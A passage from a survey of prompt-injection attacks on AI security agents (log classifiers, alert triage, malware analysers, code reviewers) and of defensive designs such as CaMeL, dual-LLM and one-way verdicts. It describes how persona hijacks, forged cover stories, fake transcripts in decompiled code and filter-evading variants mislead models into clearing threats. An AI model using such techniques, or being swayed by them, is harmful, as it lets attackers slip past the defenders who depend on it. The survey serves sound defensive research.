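| Classification, persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

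Direct overrides never worked in classification and succeeded at most 15 percent of the time in the other tasks. Obfuscated payloads never worked in any task. The researchers didn't test the malicious entries without added text, so they didn't measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes. But the model made no mistakes on the entries with obfuscated payloads, which suggests that ordinary mistakes were very rare and that the persona hijacks and context manipulation caused most of the failures in the table.

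Summaries were the easiest to manipulate, probably because a summary can mislead without containing a false verdict. The model could omit the attack, describe it mildly or conclude that no action was needed. Pandey and Bhujang report that the manipulated summaries rarely included an explicit benign label, so a monitor that checked only for that label would miss nearly all of them.

In classification, persona hijacks succeeded 15 percent of the time with tags alone but 33 percent when the model's answers were also limited to a fixed set of labels. Pandey and Bhujang put the uncertainty of each rate at 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. They suggest that claimed authority influences the model more when its choice of answers is limited.

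Averaged over all four kinds of text, attack success fell from 26.6 percent with the plain prompt to 11.8 percent with fixed answers, but two of the four kinds hardly ever worked. For the other two, persona hijacks and context manipulation, the average fell from about 51 percent to about 24 percent, and the filter did about as well as the fixed answers. An attacker who knows which kinds work would therefore still succeed about a quarter of the time against the better defences. Pandey and Bhujang don't report how many false alarms these defences raised on the 80 harmless entries.

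### Cover stories in an alert queue

A triage agent often sees several log entries at once. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company network modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. Detection software combined suspicious events into alerts. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4, both from 2026, received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, details of the people and devices involved, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model called the alert benign with at least 70 percent confidence, the system closed it.

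In the first injection test, Canale added fixed strings to fields that an attacker could write, such as command lines and the titles of code changes. The strings included an imitation tool call and commands to classify the event as benign. Canale compared the verdicts on each case with and without the strings.

When the strings were in half of the writable fields, flash-lite encountered them in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in 7, and neither model closed a case because of them. Canale then added the strings to every attacker-writable field in the attack's events. This led flash-lite to close one case but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and described some of the altered cases as malicious.

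Canale calls this a weak test, because nobody revised the strings after they failed. The number of cases was also small. By the Wilson formula used earlier for GitHub workflows, no successes in 13 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to

1.96² / (13 + 1.96²) ≈ 23 percent.

In a stronger test, a language model wrote the attacker's text, but only in fields a real attacker would control, such as the path of the attacker's own program or the justification for emergency access. It received the verdict after each attempt and could try again.

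| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Remaining cases closed after all attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |
| The same, with a stricter rule for closing alerts | 30% | 8% |

The stricter rule let the model close an alert only if it stated at least 90 percent confidence and the detection software had scored the alert's risk below 0.9.

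The texts that worked gave false, innocent explanations for the activity. One said the engineering team had authorised a debugger for an urgent repair, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third cited a false ticket number as justification. Telling the model to treat fields as data didn't protect it, because these texts contained false information and no instructions.

Some of flash-lite's later failures may have been due to chance. In the test with fixed strings, about 10 percent of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the injection. If each new attempt had a 10 percent chance of closing the alert whatever the text, and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would succeed

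1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57 percent

of the time, which is almost exactly the measured rate. This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because verdicts can also change in the defender's favour and successive attempts are probably not independent. The 22 percent success rate at the first attempt is better evidence that the cover stories themselves worked.

The test also favoured the attacker by revealing every verdict. Real intruders seldom see a triage agent's verdicts, although they may infer one when the company locks them out.

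Ordinary mistakes harmed the defender about as much as the cover stories did. In a separate run without injections, flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. Some attacks had caused several alerts, so an analyst could still find them, but flash-lite left no open alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 left none for 12.

Canale then tested Gemini 4 in a complete system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached an analyst whatever the model decided. The attacker tried cover stories on seven of the remaining attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time the same attack had caused another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, so none of the seven was hidden. Seven cases are too few to show that such a system is safe. In three new simulated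 periods, the model's ordinary mistakes hid four attacks.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Pandey and Bhujang report success rates of up to 96 percent, while Canale's fixed strings had almost no effect. Much of this difference comes from the kind of text. Canale's fixed strings were mostly commands, and commands also failed to change GPT-4o-mini's classifications. The persona hijacks that worked on GPT-4o-mini resemble the cover stories that worked on Gemini, since both include an approval that the model can't check. But a persona hijack also includes a request for a benign verdict, so it's unclear from the results whether the false approval or the request had more effect.

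The tasks also differed, since the 96 percent figure was for summaries and Canale asked only for verdicts on alerts. GPT-4o-mini judged each entry by itself, while the Gemini models could compare the attacker's text with other events and the company's own records. The Gemini models also always had a warning about untrusted fields. A similar warning, together with tags, cut GPT-4o-mini's persona hijacks in classification from 68 to 15 percent. The Gemini models are also about two years newer. Nobody has tried the same texts in both settings, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

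Testing an agent only with commands could easily mislead an operator, because an agent can pass such a test easily and still accept a false claim of approval. Pandey and Bhujang used earlier research to write a simple program that imitated a model's mistakes. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92 percent of the time against classification with a plain prompt, but none did.

### From a malware sample into a model's context

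Malware authors usually distribute compiled programs, which contain machine code instead of readable source code. A sentence can survive the compilation and reach a model in four steps:

1. The author stores the sentence as a string, a piece of text that the program keeps as data. A comment wouldn't work, because the compiler discards comments. The compiler also tends to drop strings that the program never uses, so the author makes some step of the program depend on this one.
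2. The compiler produces the machine code and copies the string into the finished file.
3. An analyst's tools turn the file back into something readable. One tool lists the strings. A disassembler translates the machine code into assembly language, which names each basic operation. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate source code, with the string at the point where the program uses it.
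4. The harness passes the tools' output to the model as the result of a tool call.

Each tool can work correctly and still pass the attacker's text to the AI analyst. The attacker can also choose the file's product name, version number, dates and section names, which many analysis systems extract as well. Some evidence is harder to forge, such as another company's valid digital signature or what the program does when it runs.

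### Samples found in circulation

In June 2025, somebody uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author had named Skynet. It contained a string written to make a language model forget its instructions, act as a calculator and answer that it had found no malware.

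Check Point Research gave the code to two 2025 OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the command and continued their analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it collected files from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen. The researchers considered it an experiment or a component of something else, and could only guess why its author had included the command.

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a much more capable program that steals browser data and stored passwords from Macs and gives its operator remote control of them. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

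The file contains 38 false system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all. They report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws in the analysis. The markers around the messages imitate those a harness might use to separate a sample's data from the harness's instructions. SentinelLABS believes the author wanted an AI agent to doubt its session and then abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

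SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on a model, so whether they work is unknown. If a message does make the model abandon its analysis, the program gets through only if the harness treats a missing verdict as harmless. The same is true of the phishing pages that made GPT-5 refuse to answer.

Other malware authors have tried to stop the analysis instead of changing its result. SentinelLABS cites two examples. A malicious software package from the Hades campaign began with a false prompt, and the leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from examining it. These cases show that attackers expect AI analysts to read their files, but none shows an AI analyst being deceived.

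### A false analysis inside the program

Researchers have deceived AI analysts in experiments, mostly with harmless programs. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) used Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, and GhidraMCP, which lets a language model operate Ghidra.

One attack string imitates a record of the model's own work. It contains a claim that the first decompilation went wrong, followed by a fake tool call, the decompiled code of a different program, and a claim that only this version is accurate. The real decompiler includes the string in its output, so the model may mistake that code for a second, corrected result.

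The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find wording that worked. It tries many texts, keeps the best and combines or alters them to make new ones. They ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. In one example, a program that printed a greeting contained the code of a program that printed Fibonacci numbers, and Qwen3-8B reported that the file printed Fibonacci numbers.

The attack worked on all four programs that Crawford and colleagues tried, and the same files deceived GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from 2025. In the greeting example, it found the greeting among the strings the program printed but didn't take it into account. In another case, it described a similar clue as code left over from an older program.

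Results from four very short programs and two open models are weak evidence about real malware and frontier models. The method is also limited by Ghidra, which cuts off strings after 2,048 characters, so the false code has to fit within that length. Even then, a human analyst would probably notice such a long and pointless string.

### Filtering the program's strings

A false transcript needs markers that separate the speakers, so a filter might look for those markers. Crawford and McClure (2026) made 20 programs with attack strings and tested two filters on them in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*.

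The simpler filter searched for text in angle brackets, which the usual markers contain. Replacing the angle brackets with square ones got all 20 programs past it, but also made the attack less effective because the models no longer recognised the markers as easily. Of the 20 programs, the number that succeeded fell from 20 to 8 against Qwen3-8B and from 13 to 10 against GPT-OSS-120B.

The other filter was a small neural network trained to recognise attack strings. It detected all 20 programs from their lists of strings, whichever kind of bracket the attacks used. It was less reliable on decompiled code, where it flagged 15 of the 24 functions containing the original attacks and 17 of 24 when the attacks used square brackets.

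Crawford and McClure then adapted the attacks to the neural filter. In one version, an unprintable character kept the attack text out of the list of strings, but the text still appeared in the decompiled code given to the model. A filter that checked only the list flagged none of the 20 programs, and the attack deceived Qwen3-8B in 18 of them. When the filter checked the decompiled code instead, the genetic algorithm still found a text that passed the filter and deceived the model for 13 of the 20 programs.

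The filter therefore has to check exactly the text the model will read, and even then it stops only some adapted attacks. The results for attacks that stay visible in the list of strings are harder to interpret, because the paper reports in one place that the search found no text the filter accepted, and in another that the search succeeded for all 20 programs, apparently after it could also vary the markers.

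### Commands and misleading evidence

A malware sample can contain commands to the agent, such as to skip a check or return a certain verdict. The file's author has no right to instruct the agent, so a harness can rule out every command in the file. A sample can also contain misleading evidence, which gives the agent a false reason to reach a conclusion on its own. A harness can't simply rule out this evidence, because the agent's job is to examine the file's contents.

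In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested both. The test programs were harmless, and each had a clean version and an altered version that produced the same results on a fixed set of inputs. The main experiment used 20 programs and two language models, for 40 cases per comparison.

For the commands, Santos-Grueiro planted text that suggested an unsafe action. When the harness mixed this text into the rest of the context, the models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, but never for the clean versions. When the harness presented the text only as data, they still proposed it in 15 cases. A separate program then checked each proposed tool call against what the analyst had permitted. It blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 of the analyst's legitimate requests.

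These results are a reason not to assume that commands no longer work. The commands that failed in the log studies were mostly demands for a verdict. A suggestion for the next step of an analysis looks more like ordinary work, and an agent that can run tools has more ways to act on it. But the effect may depend on the setup, since the planted text led to no unsafe proposals in a later test by Santos-Grueiro, where the models could run a limited set of tools.

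The misleading evidence was a false claim about what a program could do, such as steal passwords. A single string can support such a claim several times because it appears in the list of strings, in the decompiled code, and in a summary of either one. An agent may count these as three independent findings, although they all come from the same string.

Santos-Grueiro tested two rules for accepting claims on the same draft reports. Both rules required enough supporting records. The rule that counted each record separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims, while the rule that counted all records from the same place in the file as one accepted none. Both rules accepted all 40 true claims.

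Adding analysis tools made the problem worse. In a further experiment with 16 programs, the models received results from Ghidra and two other tools, r2pipe and angr. When records were counted separately, no single-tool report had enough support for the false claim in the eight programs checked this way, but reports that combined the three tools had enough in all 32 cases. Grouping the records by origin again prevented every false acceptance and kept all 32 true claims.

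The grouping works only if the harness has recorded where each piece of evidence came from. An attacker could also plant several separate strings, which the rule might count as independent because it isn't designed to detect that they share an author. The rule therefore still needs to require stronger evidence, such as code that the program can reach.

### Malware that claims to be a security product

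Security software and malware can look alike because both may watch the keyboard, capture the screen, inspect other programs and start automatically with the computer. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) exploited this resemblance. The paper is unrelated to the study of code comments mentioned earlier, which has the same name.

Researchers added a section of text that the computer never executes to each of 50 malicious Windows programs. The text claimed that the program was part of a real security product and explained its suspicious abilities as normal features. The researchers also changed details such as the date and file size to fit the story. They didn't change the code or the list of system functions each program uses. This should preserve the programs' behaviour, but the researchers didn't run the altered versions to confirm it.

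Each model received a structured report on the file, including its strings, sections and system functions, and classified it as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had correctly classified 35 of the 50 original programs as malicious, so Choi and colleagues used these 35 for the main comparison. Direct commands to the model changed none of these verdicts to benign, but the cover story changed 30 of them.

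| Model and year | Called benign with the cover story | Called anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 2026 | 0 of 35 (0%) | 25 of 35 (71.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | 0 of 35 (0%) | 15 of 35 (42.9%) |

The newer models never called a malicious program benign, but they often called one merely suspicious, which could move it down an analyst's queue. The last column overstates the effect on these two models, because the researchers selected the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already called some of them suspicious before the attack.

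The content of the story affected Gemini's verdicts more than the altered dates and file sizes that supported it. Choi and colleagues tested three stories without those details. A claim that the file was an academic sample produced 14 benign verdicts out of 35, and a claim that it was part of an authorised security test produced 18. The security-product story produced 29, one fewer than the complete attack. It included a reason for each suspicious ability, while the other two contained only a general assurance.

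The same idea worked less well on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled software for hijacking routers and other small devices. After the researchers adapted the story to a Linux security product, Gemini called 16 of the programs benign, and the newer models again called none benign. There is little reason for a security product to behave like router malware, so the story probably explained less of the evidence.

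Choi and colleagues then told Gemini that the attacker controlled strings and metadata and that it should verify any claims a file contained about itself. Benign verdicts on the 35 Windows programs fell from 29 to 15. The warning corrected 14 verdicts and introduced no new errors, so it clearly helped, but the model still accepted the story for 43 percent of the programs.

The researchers recommend checking the claims outside the model. For example, a harness can verify from a program's digital signature whether the named company signed the file, then give the model the result. The researchers didn't build or test such a system. Their samples included no legitimate software, so the experiment doesn't show how often the sceptical prompt would cause the model to flag a real security product as malicious.

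## Designing an agent for hostile input

An operator can protect an agent's actions much more firmly than its verdicts. Ordinary code can prevent the text of an email from determining which tools the agent runs. But the agent has to judge the email by its contents, so the sender can always influence the verdict.

### Capabilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He advises users never to combine all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in security.

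Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, either from a person or from "another reliable means of validation".

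Closing a phishing alert counts as "changing state" under Meta's rule because it removes the alert from the analysts' queue, even though it sends nothing to the attacker. Microsoft's phishing agent reads strangers' emails, can search the organisation's security data and resolves alerts by itself, so it appears to have all three properties in the rule. Something other than the model would then have to confirm each closure.

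Microsoft recommends the same rule for AI workflows on GitHub. A project that wants to review pull requests from outside contributors can follow it in three ways.

| Property given up | Resulting review agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reviews only trusted authors' changes | Strangers get no automatic review |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Reads public code on a machine without secrets, and posts comments | It can't consult private code or internal documents |
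| Changing state and communicating | Writes a draft for a maintainer to post | A maintainer has to handle every review |

The second option suits most public projects because their code is already public. Noma Security's disclosure of GitLost in July 2026 showed the danger of adding private data. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a public issue steered an agent that could also read private repositories and post public comments.

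Meta warns that its rule doesn't prevent less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. But a false answer may be all an attacker needs from a security agent.

### Separating the reader from the part that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle. The table applies these patterns to security work.

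| Pattern | Possible use | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from fixed commands and never sees the results | Turn an analyst's request into a command to block a sender | The model can't judge an email it never reads |
| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Fetch a change, run the tests, post one comment | The agent can't pursue a surprise, and the attacker can influence the comment |
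| Map-reduce: a separate model instance reads each item and returns a restricted value | Read each reported email separately | The instances can't compare emails |
| Dual LLM: one model plans and another reads | Keep the author's text away from the model that controls the tools | The attacker can still corrupt the values the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program before reading untrusted text | Define a whole review as a program | The program has to anticipate every step |
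| Context minimisation: the harness deletes text it no longer needs | Delete a description after extracting its claims | Later steps lose the explanation |

Willison (2023) introduced the dual-LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$summary`. The privileged model can then have `$summary` displayed to the user without receiving its contents.

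Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply their patterns to an agent that writes software. In their safest version, the agent sees only a strictly formatted list of available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example, and never sees outside code or documentation. A code reviewer can't work this way because it has to read the attacker's code to find a vulnerability, but the operator can still remove the tools from the agent that reads it.

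### Tracking where data came from

In the dual-LLM pattern, an attacker can still manipulate the data that the quarantined model extracts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

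Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where a step depends on untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts the value.
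3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the operator's policy. If the policy permits emails only to trusted addresses, an address taken from the notes needs the user's approval.

In code review, CaMeL would write its program from the operator's instruction to review a pull request and post the findings. A hostile pull request title couldn't add a step that reads credentials, because the program would exist before any model had read the title. If the review also drew on a private repository, its findings would be tagged private, and a policy could stop the agent from posting them publicly. An ordinary sandbox is less precise because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, one that permits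 email also permits a plausible email containing stolen data.

These guarantees cover which steps run and where data goes, but the quarantined model could still miss a vulnerability, and CaMeL would post the mistaken review.

Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved CaMeL's usefulness in a set of banking tasks. They also found two ways for secrets to escape the tracking. In one, a secret condition makes the program skip an instruction that would have changed a variable. The interpreter tags only variables that the program changes, so the unchanged variable stays public and reveals the condition. In the other, an attacker learns one bit from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and CaMeL's retry loop lets the attacker repeat this, so a 128-bit key would take 128 attempts.

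Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose data tracking they had shown to be sound with machine-checked proofs. The agent resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

#### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system with one agent that reads a database, another that sends messages and a third that coordinates them. All three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no extra policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

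The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with separate channels. Separating the channels made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models. The 0.2 percent rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker who knows about the weak boundary between agents can target it. A security operations centre has the same problem if the summary from an agent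 that analyses phishing emails becomes part of another agent's instructions.

### What a fixed answer format can do

A fixed format can keep an attacker's instructions from passing between agents. If a phishing reader must answer "harmless", "unclear", "suspicious" or "malicious", each answer carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

of information. It can't contain a command or a web address, and leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 128 answers.

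An agent restricted to a fixed set of answers can still be manipulated into choosing the wrong one, such as labeling a phishing email "harmless". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hiring assistant that extracts each applicant's years of experience as a number. A hidden instruction in a résumé can't make the assistant reject other applicants, because the assistant outputs only a number, but it can inflate that number.

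Nasr and colleagues show how an attacker can redirect a model without changing the format of its answer. They attacked Data Sentinel, which checks for injections by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. One of their texts gave the model a new explanation of its task and of how to choose between two labels. Across two classification tasks, they could make the model do the wrong task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

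A structured answer can still carry an injection in a free-text field, such as one called "reason". The harness should pass the next component only the fields with restricted values, and show the explanation to people as plain text without working links.

### Evidence before explanations

A reviewer can examine the code before reading what its author says about it. The harness first gives the model the code without comments, title, description or commit messages, and stores the model's findings. The model then reads the author's text. It may add findings or attach the author's reply to existing ones, but it can't delete any findings.

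This order keeps much of the benefit of redacting PR metadata while still letting honest authors explain themselves. The evidence for it is indirect. Storing the first findings would have helped against Gong and colleagues' attack on the collection library, where a false explanation hid a route that the reviewer could find from the code alone. The drawbacks are a second model run and probably more mistaken objections for maintainers to read.

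Evidence and claims are harder to separate in an email. A request for a password is evidence of what the sender wants, but a statement that the IT department approved the request is only a claim. The agent can start with the link destinations, the results of any sender checks and the fields on any login form, then look for claims it needs to verify.

The answer to a claim should come from somewhere the author can't write.

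| Claim | Independent check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| This email is part of a security exercise | The company's list of current exercises | The list is out of date |
| A supplier has changed its bank account | A call to the number already in the purchasing system | The caller uses the number in the email |
| All tests pass | The result taken directly from the test service | The pull request also weakened the tests |
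| Another function checks permissions | A test that makes the request without permission | The test misses a second route |

InjectDefuser's list of genuine domains is a check of this kind. Two tools aren't independent if both return text the attacker wrote. For example, a search for a protective function may find only a comment that mentions it.

### Raising an alarm without clearing an item

The safest use of a verdict that an attacker can influence is to let it raise suspicion but never lower it. If 0 means harmless and 3 means malicious, the harness can calculate

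final level = max(level from fixed rules, level from the model).

If the model can only raise the threat level that the rules set for an email, an attacker who fully controls the model can make the email look worse but can't bring it below that level. The harness can close an alert only if the model classifies it as harmless and there are independent grounds for closing it.

This precaution is costly for phishing triage. Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, 900 of them harmless, and that analysts need half an hour for each one they check. Fixed rules can confirm that 500 of the harmless emails came from known automated senders. An agent that never made mistakes and could close anything would leave 100 emails for the analysts. With one-way verdicts, they also have to check the 400 harmless emails that the rules can't confirm, which takes

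400 × 0.5 = 200 hours.

The agent can reduce that time by collecting evidence and putting urgent cases first. An organisation may still decide that 200 hours is too much and accept some closures based only on the model's verdict. If it does, it should at least exclude emails that could lead to a large loss.

One-way verdicts have little downside in code review. The agent can request changes, but its approval never counts towards a merge, so a maintainer makes the same decision as before. The remaining risk is that an attacker triggers false alarms to waste people's time, so the harness should group duplicate alarms and limit how many reviews one account can start.

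### When human approval helps

Human approval works best for rare actions with clear consequences. A person asked to approve sending a file to an unfamiliar address has a good chance of stopping a theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect confirmation to be a fairly light burden for users of a desktop email assistant, because they asked for the email and are willing to check it.

Human approval is a weaker defense when the person can't see the danger. An email can hide data in characters that don't print. A hijacked coding agent can add a malicious package's name to the code instead of asking to download the package, so that the developer downloads it later. In the Comment and Control attack, the user who started Copilot Agent approved a request without seeing its hidden part.

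Frequent approval requests also wear people down. Willison warns that users who must constantly approve actions may start saying yes to everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. An analyst with eight hours to review 90 proposed closures has about five minutes for each, though a full check can take half an hour.

The analyst could instead check 16 of the 90 fully, chosen at random. Any one wrong closure would then have an 18 percent chance of being in the sample. If a campaign caused ten wrong closures over several days, the chance of sampling at least one would be

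1 − (1 − 16/90)^10 ≈ 86 percent.

Random checks are therefore good at exposing a campaign and poor at stopping a single targeted email.

A persuasive AI summary can make human approval nearly useless. If the summary repeats the attacker's cover story as fact, the analyst reads that story in the words of the company's own tool. The approval screen should first show the exact action and the results of independent checks, with the model's explanation below them. For example, if a pull request deletes a permission check, the maintainer should see the deletion before any claim that the check is unnecessary.

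### A phishing-triage agent from start to finish

This design gives each job to a separate component. Only one of them is a language model.

| Stage | Input | Permissions | Output | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The raw email | No network, no other mail | Sender checks, links, visible text, hidden text marked as hidden | A flaw in the parser, or a display that differs from the employee's |
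| Collect evidence | Links and attachments | An isolated browser without company logins; reputation services | Screenshots, form fields, domain details | The site shows the scanner a harmless page |
| Read | One email and its evidence | No tools, no memory of other emails | One of four verdicts, one of eight requested actions, yes or no for five kinds of claim | The sender misleads the model |
| Decide | The restricted answers, the parser's results, company records | Read access to those records | Close, keep open or mark urgent | A record is wrong, or an attacker controls a trusted sender |
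| Update | The decision and the alert's number | Change that one alert | A new status and a log entry | A software fault or an overly broad credential |
| Check | Open alerts and a random sample of closed ones | The analyst's normal access | The final judgment | Fatigue, or a wrong closure outside the sample |

The component that collects evidence opens only links that the parser found, and it opens them by a fixed rule. If a model with access to secrets could choose one link from 1,024, its choice would reveal

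log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

to whoever ran the sites, much as Claude Code could leak data through download counters.

Apart from its verdict, nothing the reader reports should count towards closing an alert. In this design, the harness closes an alert only if the reader judges the message harmless and the message came from one of the company's listed automated senders, passed the sender checks, links only to listed domains and has no attachment. The harness doesn't close alerts on messages from individual correspondents, however long the company has known them.

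Suppose an employee reports an invoice that seems to come from a printing supplier. Hidden text in it says that the security team has already verified the sender. The parser marks that text as hidden and finds a link to a domain registered two days earlier, where the browser finds a Microsoft login form. The hidden claim leads the reader to return "harmless", but the sender isn't on the list, so the alert stays open. A fixed rule also marks the alert urgent because the login form is on a new domain.

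Suppose the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox and asks for payment to a new bank account. The message contains no link and passes every sender check. The alert stays open because the supplier is an ordinary correspondent. The analyst then calls the number in the purchasing system, a step the design depends on.

The design fails if an attacker takes over one of the listed automated senders. The operator should also leave notifications off the list if they repeat what customers type into a form, since an attacker could write a lure in the form.

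### A reviewer of outside pull requests from start to finish

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an architecture that suits much of this task. GitHub Agentic Workflows run the agent in a container that holds no secrets. A separate proxy adds the model key to the agent's requests, another component holds the GitHub credentials, and a firewall limits network access. The agent gets a read-only copy of the runner's files, with empty folders hiding selected paths.

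The agent can't write to GitHub directly. It places proposed changes in a buffer, and after it exits, other software checks their kind, number and content. For instance, a project can permit comments but not new issues. In GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a second job checks for attacks before a third job with write permission applies the changes. The second job uses AI by default, so an attacker may be able to deceive it too.

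The standard settings don't work for reviewing outside contributions. Pull requests from forks don't start these workflows unless the project permits them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that selects content by how much the maintainers trust its author or whether they have endorsed it. It recommends limiting code-review agents to material the project has already merged, which would hide every new pull request from a stranger. The design below applies that filter to surrounding discussions but lets the agent read the pull request itself, treating it as hostile data.

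| Stage | Input | Permissions | Output | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One exact version of the pull request | Read public code | Changed code, author's text, and configuration files from the base branch | The harness loads an unfamiliar file type as instructions |
| Review code | Code without comments or metadata | A sandbox with a model proxy, no secrets, no shared cache, no other network access | Findings with file, line and a test where possible | The model misses a vulnerability |
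| Check claims | The author's text and the stored findings | The same kind of sandbox, started afresh | Replies and test results attached to findings | A false claim survives a weak test |
| Check output | The proposed review | No network | One comment of limited length, without links or recognised credentials | The comment is misleading |
| Post | The approved comment and the pull request's number from GitHub | Comment on that pull request | A published review | The credential permits more than the component should do |
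| Merge decision | The code, findings and test results | The maintainer's normal access | Merge or reject | The maintainer trusts a clean review too much |

The component that posts comments needs a narrow credential and code that restricts what it can do, because GitHub's permissions can be broader than their names suggest. In RyotaK's attack, permission to label issues also allowed its holder to edit them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. The component therefore accepts one comment and ignores any other request, even if GitHub would permit it.

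Suppose a stranger opens a pull request that tidies up the download code of a file-sharing project and deletes the check that a user owns the requested file. The stranger claims in the description that another component already makes this check, and adds an AGENTS.md file instructing reviewers to leave access control to a different team.

1. The snapshot keeps the owner's AGENTS.md from the base branch. The contributor's version reaches the model only as a changed file.
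2. The model reviews the code, notices the missing check and writes a test in which one user requests another user's file. The test succeeds in getting the file, so the harness stores the finding.
3. The model reads the description and accepts the claim about the other component. It can't delete the finding, so the harness attaches the claim beside the test result that contradicts it.
4. The output check passes one comment, which the posting component publishes. A maintainer sees the deleted check and the failed test, and rejects the change.

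If the attacker leaves the ownership check in place but adds a less obvious route to the files that bypasses the check, the model may miss that route and report no findings. Isolating the agent does not prevent this error. The agent's review comment should therefore list what the agent examined and avoid calling the change safe. When the contributor revises a rejected pull request, the reviewer should inspect the whole change again, not only the repair.

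The design also has practical drawbacks. GitHub acknowledges that coding agents need compilers and other tools, which are hard to provide without exposing more of the machine. Tests that need an outside service won't run in this sandbox, and the model can't use an honest contributor's comments during its first pass.

### Testing the actions with a hijacked model

An operator can test the protection of actions without finding a successful injection. The tester replaces the model with a program that returns the worst outputs it can. In the phishing design, the reader has

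4 × 8 × 2^5 = 1,024

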